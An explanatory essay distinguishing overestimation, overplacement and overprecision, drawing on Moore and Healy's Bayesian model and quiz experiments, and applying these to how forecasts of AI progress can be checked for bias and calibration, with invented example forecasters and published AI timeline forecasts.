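# Which kind of overconfidence distorts forecasts of AI progress

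## Three errors that share the name overconfidence

Overconfidence is being more confident than the facts justify. In arguments about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve, people use the word for three errors: expecting too much too soon, being too sure of a date, and thinking too highly of one's own company's chances. Psychologists treat these as separate errors, and correcting a forecast requires knowing which one it contains. For instance, persuading a forecaster to be less sure of a date doesn't correct a date that is ten years too late.

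Suppose a researcher at an AI company says, "I'm 90% sure AI will pass this test between 2028 and 2031, and my lab will do it first." Her range could be too narrow. If she makes many forecasts like this and the truth falls inside her ranges only half the time, she is claiming too much certainty, whether the misses are early or late. Her dates could also be off in one direction, with AI passing the test in 2027 or not until 2036. And a rival lab could get there first. She can make one of these errors without the others. A rival's system could pass the test in 2030, within her range, or her own lab's could pass it in 2027, sooner than she expected.

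A single result is weak evidence of overconfidence, though. A forecaster whose 90% ranges are the right width will still miss one time in ten, and a lab that really is ahead of its rivals can still be overtaken.

### The definitions

The usual definitions come from Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, who explain each error with a ten-question quiz.

*Overestimation* is thinking that your own ability, performance, control or chance of success is greater than it is. A student who believes she got five questions right, when she got three, has overestimated her score. *Overplacement* is ranking yourself too high against other people, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class did better. *Overprecision* is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. For example, a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored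 below 5, but 20 of them scored above 5. If their certainty had been justified, at most about ten would have. Overprecision doesn't require a high opinion of yourself, since these students were too sure that they had done badly.

Moore and Healy also put the definitions into arithmetic. Write E[Xᵢ] for the score a student expects to get and xᵢ for the score she gets, and use j for another quiz-taker picked at random. Then:

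overestimation = E[Xᵢ] − xᵢ

overplacement = (E[Xᵢ] − E[Xⱼ]) − (xᵢ − xⱼ)

The second formula subtracts her real lead from the lead she believes she has. If she expects 6 for herself and 4 for a classmate, and both get 7, she has underestimated her own score by one point and overplaced herself by two. Moore and Healy explain such mixtures with a Bayesian model in which people know their own results imperfectly and other people's even less well. Overprecision means that she concentrates her probabilities on too narrow a range of possible scores.

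A measure of overplacement has to subtract the real lead from the claimed one. Krueger and Heck's *The End of Overconfidence* describes overplacement more loosely, as a positive difference between how people assess themselves and how they assess others. Read literally, that definition would count the best student in a class as overplacing herself for knowing that she is the best, and a leading AI lab as overplacing itself for correctly saying that it leads. The real scores are unnecessary only when the claims cannot all be true. Most of a class can be above the average but not above the median, so if a majority claim to be above the median, some of them are wrong. Likewise, if three labs each announce that they will be first, at least two are mistaken.

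This division has become standard. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), a replication of an older experiment on how people rank themselves, lists the same three errors and notes that early research treated overconfidence as a single thing.

Psychologists have studied the three errors unevenly. Moore and Healy searched PsycINFO, a database of psychology papers, for the word "overconfidence" and got 365 hits, 72% of them empirical studies. Roughly 64% of those studies examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. The overplacement figure is low partly because of vocabulary, since a search for "better-than-average" found another 146 articles. Still, someone who cites "the research on overconfidence" against an AI forecast is mostly citing studies of people judging their own performance, which many AI forecasters are not doing.

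### Why "how sure are you?" mixes two errors

Another problem with that 64% is that about three quarters of the overestimation studies asked people how sure they were of one answer at a time. In a classic version from 1977, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely their answer was to be right, from 50% to 100%. People's confidence exceeded their accuracy.

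When people rate their confidence in each answer, the results can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Suppose a person is 90% sure of each of her answers to a hundred questions and gets 70 right. She overestimated her performance, because she expected 90 correct answers, and she was overprecise, because she was too certain of her answers. The same 20-point gap is the only evidence for both errors.

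Moore and Healy argue that a measure can separate the errors only if a person could show one without the other. For example, a person should be able to be too sure of having done badly, which combines overprecision with underestimation. A question with two options rules this out. If the question is whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, being too sure that you were wrong to pick "precious stone" is the same as being too sure that absinthe is a liqueur.

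They solved the problem by asking about a set of questions together. In their own experiment, participants gave a probability for every possible score on a ten-question quiz, from 0 to 10. The average of those scores, weighted by probability, is the score a person expects, and comparing it with the real score shows overestimation or underestimation. The spread of the probabilities separately shows how certain the person is, so someone can overestimate their score while being unsure of it, or underestimate it while being certain.

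Researchers still use the older method because it is convenient. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults 18 short videos each and asked them which were AI-generated. Beforehand, the participants guessed how many they would get right and where they would rank among 100 American adults. After each video, they rated their certainty. On average they expected to get 62% right and got about 62% right, so there was almost no overestimation. Their average certainty, 64%, was also close to their accuracy. Yet they ranked themselves 12.8 percentile points too high. A single "overconfidence" score would have hidden the differences between these results.

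Xue and colleagues computed overprecision from the video-by-video ratings, and they acknowledge that this approach cannot cleanly distinguish it from overestimation. Part of the 12.8 points could also reflect a difference between comparison groups, because the participants ranked themselves against American adults in general, while the researchers ranked them against the other participants.

When a yes-or-no forecast about AI turns out wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the forecaster was too certain or expected progress too soon. Suppose someone puts 90% on "an AI system will pass this test by the end of 2028", and none does. She was too sure, and she also expected progress too soon, but you can't tell from one question which error was responsible. If she had given a range of years, or probabilities for several dates, you could check separately where her forecast was centered and how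 wide it was.

### From quiz scores to AI progress

Overprecision applies to AI forecasts with little adjustment, since people can be too sure of a date just as they can be too sure of the length of the Nile. Overplacement also applies, once it is clear who is being compared with whom. A researcher may overrate her own lab relative to its rivals, and an official may overrate their own country.

Overestimation is harder to apply to forecasts of AI progress. The student in the quiz example is judging herself. An engineer who predicts when her own lab will finish a system is doing much the same, and a researcher forecasting progress in her own field is at least partly judging work she has a share in. But if an economist with no part in building AI says 2030 and the answer turns out to be 2040, the forecast was biased without the economist having overestimated their own ability or performance.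 Moore and Healy use the terms a little loosely themselves, because they also apply "underestimation" to people's expectations about future events.

An experiment from outside AI suggests that the direction of a forecasting error can depend on who makes the forecast. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish a computer assignment, and asked other students, acting as observers, to predict when those students would finish. The students doing the work were too optimistic, predicting 5.5 days on average when they actually took 6.8. The observers were too pessimistic, predicting 8.5 days even though they knew the students' own predictions. Almost half of the observers mentioned the students' past record when explaining their forecasts, but hardly any of the students did.

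The experiment shows that the direction of an error can depend on the forecaster's relation to the work, so it is worth recording the direction and the forecaster separately. The task was a computer assignment due in a week or two, which is very different from a decade of AI research, so the result is not enough to assume that AI insiders will predict dates that are too early and outsiders dates that are too late.

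*Overestimation of pace* means expecting AI progress to come faster or sooner than it does, and *underestimation of pace* means expecting it to come slower or later. "Optimistic" and "pessimistic" are poor substitutes for describing the direction of the error, because many people who expect rapid progress are frightened by it.

The *signed error* measures the size and direction of the miss by subtracting the forecast from the outcome. If a forecaster expects AI to score 60% on a test and it scores 75%, the signed error is +15 points. For dates, the signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, because an earlier date is a smaller number. A milestone forecast for 2030 that arrives in 2027 has a signed error of +3 years. A positive error therefore always means that AI did better than forecast and the forecaster underestimated the pace of progress. Psychologists use the opposite convention,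 in which a positive error means overestimation.

Keeping the sign of each error helps distinguish inaccuracy from bias, which are often confused. If one forecast is three years too early and another is three years too late, the average miss is three years, but the average signed error is zero. The two forecasts are inaccurate, but together they show no bias towards fast or slow progress.

### Medians, intervals and calibration

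Most published forecasts of AI are given as a *median*. One person's median is the year by which she thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. A group's median is the middle answer when everyone's answers are put in order. Many reports combine the two. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, for example, the group forecast is the median of the individual forecasters' medians. If three people have medians of 2028, 2031 and 2045, the group median is 2031. The distance from 2028 to 2045 shows how much they disagree with one another, but it doesn't measure how sure each of them is, and all three could be nearly certain of their own forecasts.

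You need an *interval forecast* to see how sure a person is. It gives a range and the probability that the range contains the outcome, such as "90% sure, between 2028 and 2031." Psychologists have found the strongest signs of overprecision in these forecasts. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. They add that people know their knowledge is incomplete but don't know how to account for that in the probabilities they give. Krueger and Heck call overprecision the least intuitive of the three errors, since people rarely attach a range to an estimate unless a researcher asks for one.

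A forecaster has good *calibration* when her probabilities match how often things happen. About 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance occur, and her 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time. The share of intervals that contain the outcome is called their *coverage*. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much, and her intervals can be too wide. If her 90% interval is always "between next year and the year 3000", it will almost never miss, but it should miss about one time in ten.

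Checking calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that there are none for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. It warns that a forecaster who is well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. It also finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI experts relative to skilled forecasters.

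The best-known of the latter are *superforecasters*, whom organisers select for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, or did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most qualified through the tournament. Both contests were about geopolitics, so being a superforecaster is evidence of general forecasting skill, and only indirectly of skill at forecasting AI.

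### What forecasters are asked for

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked half of the AI researchers they surveyed for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers give a median and an 80% interval, so they can in principle show whether the dates tend to be too early or too late, separately from whether respondents are too certain. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

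Forecasters in tournaments and on forecasting platforms give answers that a judge can later score, such as when a statement will come true or the probability that it will do so by a deadline. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects both kinds of answer from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Members of expert panels answer similar questions repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters who are surveyed every month.

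Company executives make predictions without a set question to answer. They typically name a capability and a year, often without a range, which gives outsiders little to test for overprecision. They may also not be sincere. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as suspecting that some of the grandest claims about AI come "with at least one eye on marketing", and Buehler and colleagues noted that promoters of large construction projects may similarly be tempted to understate time and cost to win approval. An executive who names a date without believing it is exaggerating rather than overconfident, though the published prediction may look the same.

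## Why the three errors need not occur together

After a hard test, people tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others. After an easy one, they tend to underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. Psychologists call the pattern in score estimates the *hard-easy effect*. The same student can therefore look overconfident or underconfident, depending on the test and on whether a researcher asks about her score or her rank.

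The reversal also occurs outside classrooms. Moore and Healy cite studies in which smokers overestimated their chances of getting lung cancer, yet thought they were at less risk than other smokers. New drivers rate themselves worse than average, while experienced drivers rate themselves better. In one experiment, participants on average gave themselves only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on native Amazon plants, although the other student presumably knew little about them either.

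People don't overestimate both their scores and their ranks on the same tasks, as they would if overconfidence were simply a high opinion of oneself. Moore and Healy's Bayesian model explains this without assuming vanity, by assuming that people know less about others than about themselves.

### How missing information produces both errors

Suppose a student is about to take a ten-question quiz and doesn't know how hard it will be. Her score, X, has two parts:

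X = S + L

S is the average score on the quiz, so it is high when the quiz is easy. L is the amount by which she beats or trails that average, through skill or luck. When she puts down her pen she has an impression of how she did, Y, but she may have fallen for a trick question, so the impression contains an error, E:

Y = X + E

L and E are zero on average. The variances of the three unknowns, which measure how widely each tends to vary, are vS for the ease of the quiz, vL for her skill or luck, and vE for the error. The score she expected before she saw the quiz is m.

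Now suppose her impression is better than m. Perhaps the quiz was easy, perhaps she did well, or perhaps her impression is wrong. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, divides the surprise among these explanations in proportion to their variances (if all three follow bell curves). An easy quiz and a good performance would both raise her own score, so both count towards it:

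estimate of her own score = m + (vS + vL)/(vS + vL + vE) × (Y − m)

Only an easy quiz would raise another student's score:

estimate of another student's score = m + vS/(vS + vL + vE) × (Y − m)

The fraction for another student is smaller, so she moves that estimate less. In the original article, Moore and Healy print a different fraction for her own score, with vL + vE as the numerator of the weight she gives to m. Their assumptions imply a numerator of vE alone, and the printed fraction is the correct one for another student's score. With either fraction, her estimate falls on average between m and her true score, so the direction of her error is the same.

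For example, if m is 5, vS is 4, and vL and vE are each 2, she moves three quarters of the way from 5 to her impression when she estimates her own score, and half of the way when she estimates someone else's. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 1 and her impression is accurate, she expects 2 for herself and 3 for others. She overestimates her score by a point and thinks she is a point behind when she is level. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, she expects 8 for herself and 7 for others, so she underestimates her score and overplaces herself.

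Telling her that she scored 9 would correct her estimate of her own score, but not her estimate of how she ranks. She would still attribute part of her high score to her own skill or luck, so she would expect everyone else to score only about 7.7.

She hasn't reasoned badly at any point. Over many quizzes that varied as much as she expected, her errors would cancel out. They look systematic to a researcher who sorts the quizzes by difficulty, because the researcher knows the scores and she didn't.

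### Eighteen quizzes

Moore and Healy tested the model on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student took 18 trivia quizzes, one easy, one medium and one hard on each of six topics, without knowing beforehand how hard the next one would be. Before and after each quiz, the students gave probabilities for their own score and for that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. After marking their own quiz, they estimated the other person's score again. The researchers paid them according to their rank and also for their predictions, under a rule that rewarded honest probabilities.

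Before the quizzes, the students expected an average score of 5.36 both for themselves and for the other person, so they did not start out thinking they were better than others. The averages below, from Moore and Healy's *Bayesian Overconfidence*, show what the students believed after taking a quiz but before marking it.

| Quiz | Real score | Expected own score | Expected score of another participant |
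|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 6.15 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 |

On hard quizzes, the students overestimated their scores by 0.79 points and, once real differences between people are subtracted, underplaced themselves by 1.36. On easy quizzes, they underestimated by 0.22 and overplaced by 0.48. Across the 18 quizzes, the correlation between overestimation and overplacement was −0.64. Within each quiz, however, it was positive, averaging 0.29, because a student who overestimates her own score raises both measures. Whether the two errors occur together therefore depends on whether you compare people on the same task or compare different tasks.

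Overprecision didn't reverse. The students' 90% ranges were too narrow on easy, medium and hard quizzes, and contained the true score only 73% of the time. They were worst before a quiz, when the students knew least and only 55% of the ranges contained the true score. Groups that both overplace themselves can also differ in overprecision. *Overconfidence is universal?*, a study of four populations, found that men and women could both overplace themselves, but men were generally more certain of their placement.

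The model's account of rank has weaker support than its account of scores. In *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance*, Grieco and Hogarth (2008) gave 60 people in Barcelona a 20-question test. One group had an easy version with two possible answers per question, and the other had a hard version with five. As expected, the hard-test group overestimated its score, by 2.4 questions, and the easy-test group underestimated its score, by 1.85. To measure placement, Grieco and Hogarth offered six choices between a 50-50 gamble and one in which a person's chance of winning equalled their percentile in the group. People who thought they were above the middle should have preferred to bet on their rank, but neither group showed a clear preference. After participants learned their own scores, the hard-test group became less willing to bet on rank and the easy-test group more willing, as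 the model predicts. So people treated their own results as a partial guide to everyone else's, but only once they knew those results.

### Certainty about what?

Moore and Healy also argue that overprecision makes the other two errors smaller. A student who is surer of her impression gives it more weight relative to what she expected beforehand. In the worked example, if she believes that vE is 0.5 when it is really 2, she expects 1.3 on the hard quiz instead of 2, and so overestimates her score by 0.3 instead of 1.

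Trusting her impression doesn't correct her ranking, though. She would now expect others to score about 2.5 and think she was 1.2 points behind them, which is slightly worse than before. To place herself more accurately, she has to be surer about other people, for instance by believing that students differ little from one another. Moore and Healy likewise predicted that certainty about oneself would go with smaller errors in estimation, and certainty about others with smaller errors in placement. Their data fit both predictions. Students who gave wider ranges for their own scores underestimated more on easy quizzes and overestimated more on hard ones, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.47. For ranges about other people and errors in placement, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27.

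However, these correlations concern narrow ranges, which are not necessarily *too* narrow. The students with narrow ranges were also closer to the truth, so some of them knew more. The experiment doesn't show that unwarranted certainty improved anyone's estimate.

Being too sure of an earlier expectation makes the errors larger. Suppose the student is convinced that quizzes barely differ in difficulty, and so treats vS as 1 instead of 4. After the hard quiz she expects 2.6 for herself and 4.2 for others, and both of her errors grow from 1 point to 1.6. Similarly, a forecaster who is too sure of an old view of AI progress will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke.

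The model doesn't explain where overprecision comes from. Van den Steen's *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (2011) offers one explanation that doesn't involve vanity. People give the most weight to the information they consider most precise, which tends to be information whose precision they have overestimated. As a result, they overestimate the precision of their final estimate, and this error tends to grow as they gather more data. If he is right, reading more about AI could leave a forecaster both better informed and more overprecise.

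### Extending the model to AI labs

Moore and Healy's experiment did not involve AI, but their model is easy to extend to it. Let S be the whole field's progress in a year, and L one lab's advantage over the rest. Suppose each lab expects every lab to reach five of ten milestones, and all of them reach nine. With the same variances as before, a lab that has only a rough idea of what its systems can do will believe it has reached eight and its rivals seven. Labs should therefore underestimate the pace and overrate their lead when progress beats expectations, but overestimate the pace and believe they are behind when progress disappoints.

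The prediction about pace is partly true by definition. The theory concerns judgments that people make after a task, but most AI forecasts are made beforehand. If progress beats expectations, the expectations were by definition too low, just as 5.36 was bound to be too low for an easy quiz. The model adds that people revise only partway after a surprise, so if fast progress continues, their next forecasts should also be too slow, though by less. We can't use the model to predict whether progress will be faster or slower than people expect.

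This is also hard to test on AI's history. Moore and Healy could compare 18 quizzes, but all AI forecasters live through the same few years. If a thousand researchers underestimate the pace in those years, their errors may all come from one surprise, which would be much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than a thousand independent errors.

The prediction about rank holds even if labs test their own systems and know how well they did, because a lab that knows it reached nine milestones would still expect only about 7.7 from its rivals. The more serious problem is that labs can read their rivals' published results. If a lab knew as much about a rival as about itself, and both had reached nine, it would have no reason to think it was ahead. The model therefore predicts overplacement only for work that rivals haven't revealed. Even then, labs could underrate their own position instead, because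 a rival that publishes only its best results may lead them to overrate it. We would need to look at what labs and countries say about their rivals to tell whether they do overrate their position.

### Vanity

The older explanation for overconfidence is that people like to think well of themselves. If so, they should overestimate and overplace themselves together, on both easy and hard tasks. The reversal in the quizzes doesn't fit that prediction, but vanity could still add to the errors caused by missing information. Moore and Healy accept that such motives have effects, but say their theory doesn't cover these motives.

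The two explanations are hard to tell apart. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, imagine equal numbers of bad, middling and good drivers, whose chances of an accident in a given period are 80%, 40% and zero. After one period, 60% of drivers have had no accident. Each of them can correctly infer that they have a 5 in 9 chance of being in the top third. So a majority can believe they are better than average, and some of them will be wrong, even though everyone has reasoned well.

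This defence has a limit. Suppose a fraction x of a large group each believe they have at least a probability q of being in the top y. Benoît and colleagues prove that rational people could hold these beliefs only if q × x is no greater than y. In a well-known survey, 82.5% of American drivers put themselves in the top 30%. If each meant that this was at least 50% likely, q × x is about 0.41, well above 0.30. Benoît and colleagues also ran two experiments with easy quizzes and found more overplacement than a rational group that understood the quizzes could show, though some of their tests didn't detect it. They consider Moore and Healy's experiment a sound test that found no such bias.

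Studies of how people treat news about themselves give more support to vanity as a cause of overconfidence. Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, tracked 656 undergraduates' beliefs about their rank on an IQ test as they received unreliable feedback. The students revised their beliefs too little overall, and responded more to good news than to bad. *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* reports that investors remember their returns as better than they were, and that those with rosier memories are more overconfident. The investors' overplacement and overestimation were also strongly correlated. This is poor evidence against Moore and Healy, who also found a positive correlation among people taking the same quiz. However, their model does not account for flattering memories.

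### Optimists choose the field

Choosing among options can make someone too optimistic even if she has no wish to flatter herself. Suppose she compares three equally good projects, and her estimate of each contains a random error. She picks the one that looks best, which is usually one she has overrated. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, she will on average overrate her choice by about 0.85 standard deviations of her errors with three options, and by about two with thirty. In the four studies reported in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers behaved as if unaware of this effect and were too optimistic about the options they chose.

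Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, applies the same logic to people who start with different beliefs. Each person takes the action they think most likely to succeed, and then tends to make all three errors together: overestimating its chances, expecting to outperform others, and being too sure of their estimates. Moore and Healy object that models of this kind don't predict the underconfidence in their experiment. But their students had to take every quiz, whereas founders of AI companies chose to compete.

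In Cain, Moore and Haran's *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (2015), 160 participants took an easy quiz and a hard one, then chose which to compete on for a prize. The 53 who chose the hard quiz overestimated their scores on it but were roughly right about how they compared with the whole group. On average, they thought they had scored 5.5, when they had scored 4.2. They put the average participant at 5.0, which implied a lead of about half a point, and their actual lead was about 0.6. In a second experiment, participants could also stay out of both contests, and the 33 who entered the hard one again overestimated their scores without exaggerating their lead over the whole group.

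Cain and colleagues conclude that people usually underplace themselves on hard tasks, but self-selection counteracts this, while on easy tasks it adds to overplacement. If advanced AI turns out to be harder to build than its builders expected, they could be right that they are better at it than most people but wrong about how soon they will finish.

Someone who is better than most people can still lose a contest, because the other entrants have selected themselves too. *Overconfidence* describes an experiment by the economists Camerer and Lovallo, who recruited some participants by telling them that their pay would depend on their knowledge of sports or current events. These volunteers entered contests so readily that they lost money in most rounds, apparently forgetting that their opponents had also volunteered because they thought they were good. An AI lab would make the same mistake if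 it judged its chances by comparing itself with the average technology company.

Self-selection could also affect forecasts of pace. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make it their career, so experts' forecasts will tend to be too early. In a collection of past predictions, the median date from people working on AGI was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. But AI Impacts acknowledges that the AGI researchers may simply have known more.

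A 1973 poll suggests that less selected experts may be more cautious. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that Donald Michie asked people working in or around AI when machines would reach adult human level. Of the 63 answers, 17 were for 20 years or less, and 26 were for more than 50. The post treats the poll as a single data point, and the poll can't show how much of the caution came from how Michie chose his respondents.

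Even if optimists choose AI as a career, that only explains why their dates are earlier than other people's. AI Impacts attributes most of the gap to the insiders' bias because outsiders are a much larger group. But a large group can share an error, especially if its members know little about the field. If insiders say 2035, outsiders say 2055 and the milestone arrives in 2030, even the insiders have underestimated the pace of progress.

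## How to tell from a forecasting record which error is present

A reader can check a forecaster for overprecision by comparing the share of her ranges that contained the outcome with how sure she was of them. Averaging her signed errors tests for a bias about pace, and comparing the rank she expected with the rank she earned tests for overplacement. All three checks can mislead when the record is short or when a single event decided most of the outcomes.

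### Three invented forecasters

Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara each predict how AI systems will score on ten tests, and for each score give a range that they are 80% sure will contain it. Each also predicts where they will rank for accuracy among twenty forecasters.

Five of Ana's ten ranges contain the score. AI scores below her range on two tests and above it on three. Five of Ben's ranges also contain the score, but AI scores above his range on the other five tests. Eight of Clara's ranges contain the score, as 80% ranges should, but she expected to rank second and came eleventh.

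Ana and Ben have the same coverage, so we need the size and direction of their errors to tell them apart. An error of five points may be large on one test and small on another, so we divide each signed error by the forecaster's stated uncertainty. If the forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the central forecast. A forecast of 60% with an 80% range from 50% to 70% therefore implies a standard deviation of about 7.8 points. If AI scores 75%, the signed error is +15 points and the *standardised error* is 15 ÷ 7.8, or about +1.9.

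Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's standardised errors average zero and have a variance of one. An average above zero means she underestimated the pace. A variance above one means the outcomes were more scattered than she predicted, so she was overprecise.

Suppose Ana's standardised errors are −2.5, −1.9, −0.9, −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 1.6, 1.7 and 2.2, and Ben's are −0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.7.

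| | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges containing the score | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average standardised error | 0 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Variance around that average | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected rank | 14th | 16th | 2nd |
| Actual rank | 14th | 16th | 11th |

Ana's forecasts aren't consistently too high or too low, but her ranges are too narrow. Ben's ranges are about the right width for the scatter of his errors, but they are too low. If he had raised every forecast by 1.2 of his stated standard deviations, his ranges would have contained eight of the ten scores. Making his ranges 50% wider would also have contained eight, but he would still have expected too little progress.

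Technically, Ben is also overprecise, because his 80% ranges contained the result only half the time. He should have allowed for the chance that all his forecasts were too low. But anyone looking only at his coverage would miss that he underestimated AI on nine tests out of ten.

Clara's record shows that good calibration doesn't guarantee a high rank. Her ranges matched how much she knew, but ten other people knew more. Comparing ranks is fair only if everyone answers the same questions under the same scoring rule. Luck also affects ranks, so one contest is weak evidence.

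If all twenty forecasters say where they expect to finish, we can also check the group. Their expected ranks should average 10.5, so an average of 6 would suggest that they overplace themselves. But Moore and Healy's quizzes showed that people who reason well can all think they are ahead after an easy task. We would need contests of varying difficulty to rule out this explanation.

Bell curves fit many forecasts of dates badly, because a future milestone can't arrive before today but could take decades. We can instead record where each outcome fell in the forecaster's probability distribution. If she is calibrated, about one milestone in ten should arrive before her 10% date, half before her median and nine in ten before her 90% date. If most arrive before her medians, she is underestimating the pace. If too many arrive before her 10% dates and too many after her 90% dates, she is overprecise.

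### What a short record can't settle

A calibrated forecaster has only about a 3% chance of getting five or fewer hits from ten independent 80% ranges. With five ranges instead of ten, her chance of getting three or fewer is about 26%, so that result would be very weak evidence of miscalibration.

A 3% chance means that if you look through the records of a hundred calibrated forecasters, you should expect to find about three who did as badly as Ana by bad luck. Ten ranges can also be too few to reveal a real problem. Someone whose 80% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time still has about a 63% chance of getting six or more hits out of ten.

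These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of AI. A new training method could raise scores in mathematics, programming and science in the same year, and a shortage of chips could hold all of them back. In the extreme case, where one cause determines every outcome, a calibrated forecaster would get all ten ranges right in four years out of five and all ten wrong in the fifth, because of a single surprise.

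We can estimate how much this matters. If every pair of standardised errors has a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts tell us as much about the average error as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent forecasts. Ben's average error of +1.2 would be 3.8 standard errors from zero if his ten outcomes were independent, which would be very hard to explain by luck. With the correlation, it is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so luck is a plausible explanation.

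A shared surprise also pushes the errors in the same direction, which reduces the variance around their average. This can make a calibrated forecaster look biased and an overprecise one look calibrated, so forecasts made in different years are more useful than extra questions about the same year.

Scoring only the milestones that have already happened can also mislead. In December 2026, a milestone forecast for 2035 can be in such a record only if it happened early. An unbiased forecaster would then appear to have underestimated the pace of progress. A fair check includes every forecast whose deadline has passed, whether or not the event happened.

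Disagreement among forecasters doesn't solve the problem of small samples either, because it doesn't measure how uncertain each forecaster is. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave separate forecasts in August for an "Automated Coder". They define this as AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

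| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their medians are just over two years apart, but Halstead's own 80% range is 23 years wide and Lifland's is 43.

### Overprecision outside AI

Experts can be overprecise too. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economists' predictions since 1968, including the probabilities they give to different outcomes. Campbell and Moore studied 16,559 of these forecasts. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two thirds of the time, even though they were experienced and received regular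 feedback.

The economists' problem resembles Ana's more than Ben's. They were much too sure of their forecasts, but an abstract in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports that Campbell and Moore found little evidence that the economists were consistently too optimistic about the economy.

Forecasters' overconfidence also depended on how far ahead they looked. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, compared the uncertainty that forecasters in the same survey stated with the size of their errors. According to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, the two matched on average for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones. Slashdot's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* puts the errors in the longer forecasts at two to four times the stated uncertainty. It also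 reports that for forecasts less than three months ahead, economists expected larger errors than they made.

Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) attributes this growing overconfidence to people underestimating how much underlying conditions can change over long periods. If so, a good record on questions about next month's AI models is weak evidence that the same person's ranges for 2035 are reliable.

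An experiment by Soll and colleagues helps explain why ranges are too narrow. They asked 594 people to spread probabilities over possible answers to questions about things that vary within a population, such as the commute of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. To do this well, participants had to allow for both the differences between workers' commutes and their own uncertainty about how long commutes in Philadelphia tend to be.

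The forecasters handled the variation among workers fairly well. On average, their probabilities were only slightly more concentrated than the real population. But the probabilities should have been considerably less concentrated, to allow for what the forecasters didn't know. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

Soll and colleagues also told about half of the participants the true median. This group centred their answers more accurately, which improved their calibration. The others knew less, so they should have spread their probabilities more widely, but the two groups' answers were almost equally concentrated.

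Someone forecasting AI progress from a graph of past results could make the same mistake. She might allow for the scatter of those results around the trend, but not for the chance that the trend will change or that she chose the wrong one.

Some forecasters adjust for overconfidence in their models. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead thought his model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he cut these to 60% and 80%. This made later dates more likely in his forecast, so it would not protect him if progress were faster than the model predicted.

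Even single-number estimates can sometimes reveal overprecision. Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes studies in which Mannes and Moore asked people to estimate the high temperature on random days. In some rounds, participants could win lottery tickets only if their estimate was correct or too high, so the less sure they were, the higher they should have aimed. They did aim higher, but by less than their real accuracy warranted. They adjusted enough only when the researchers exaggerated their past errors by a factor of 2.5.

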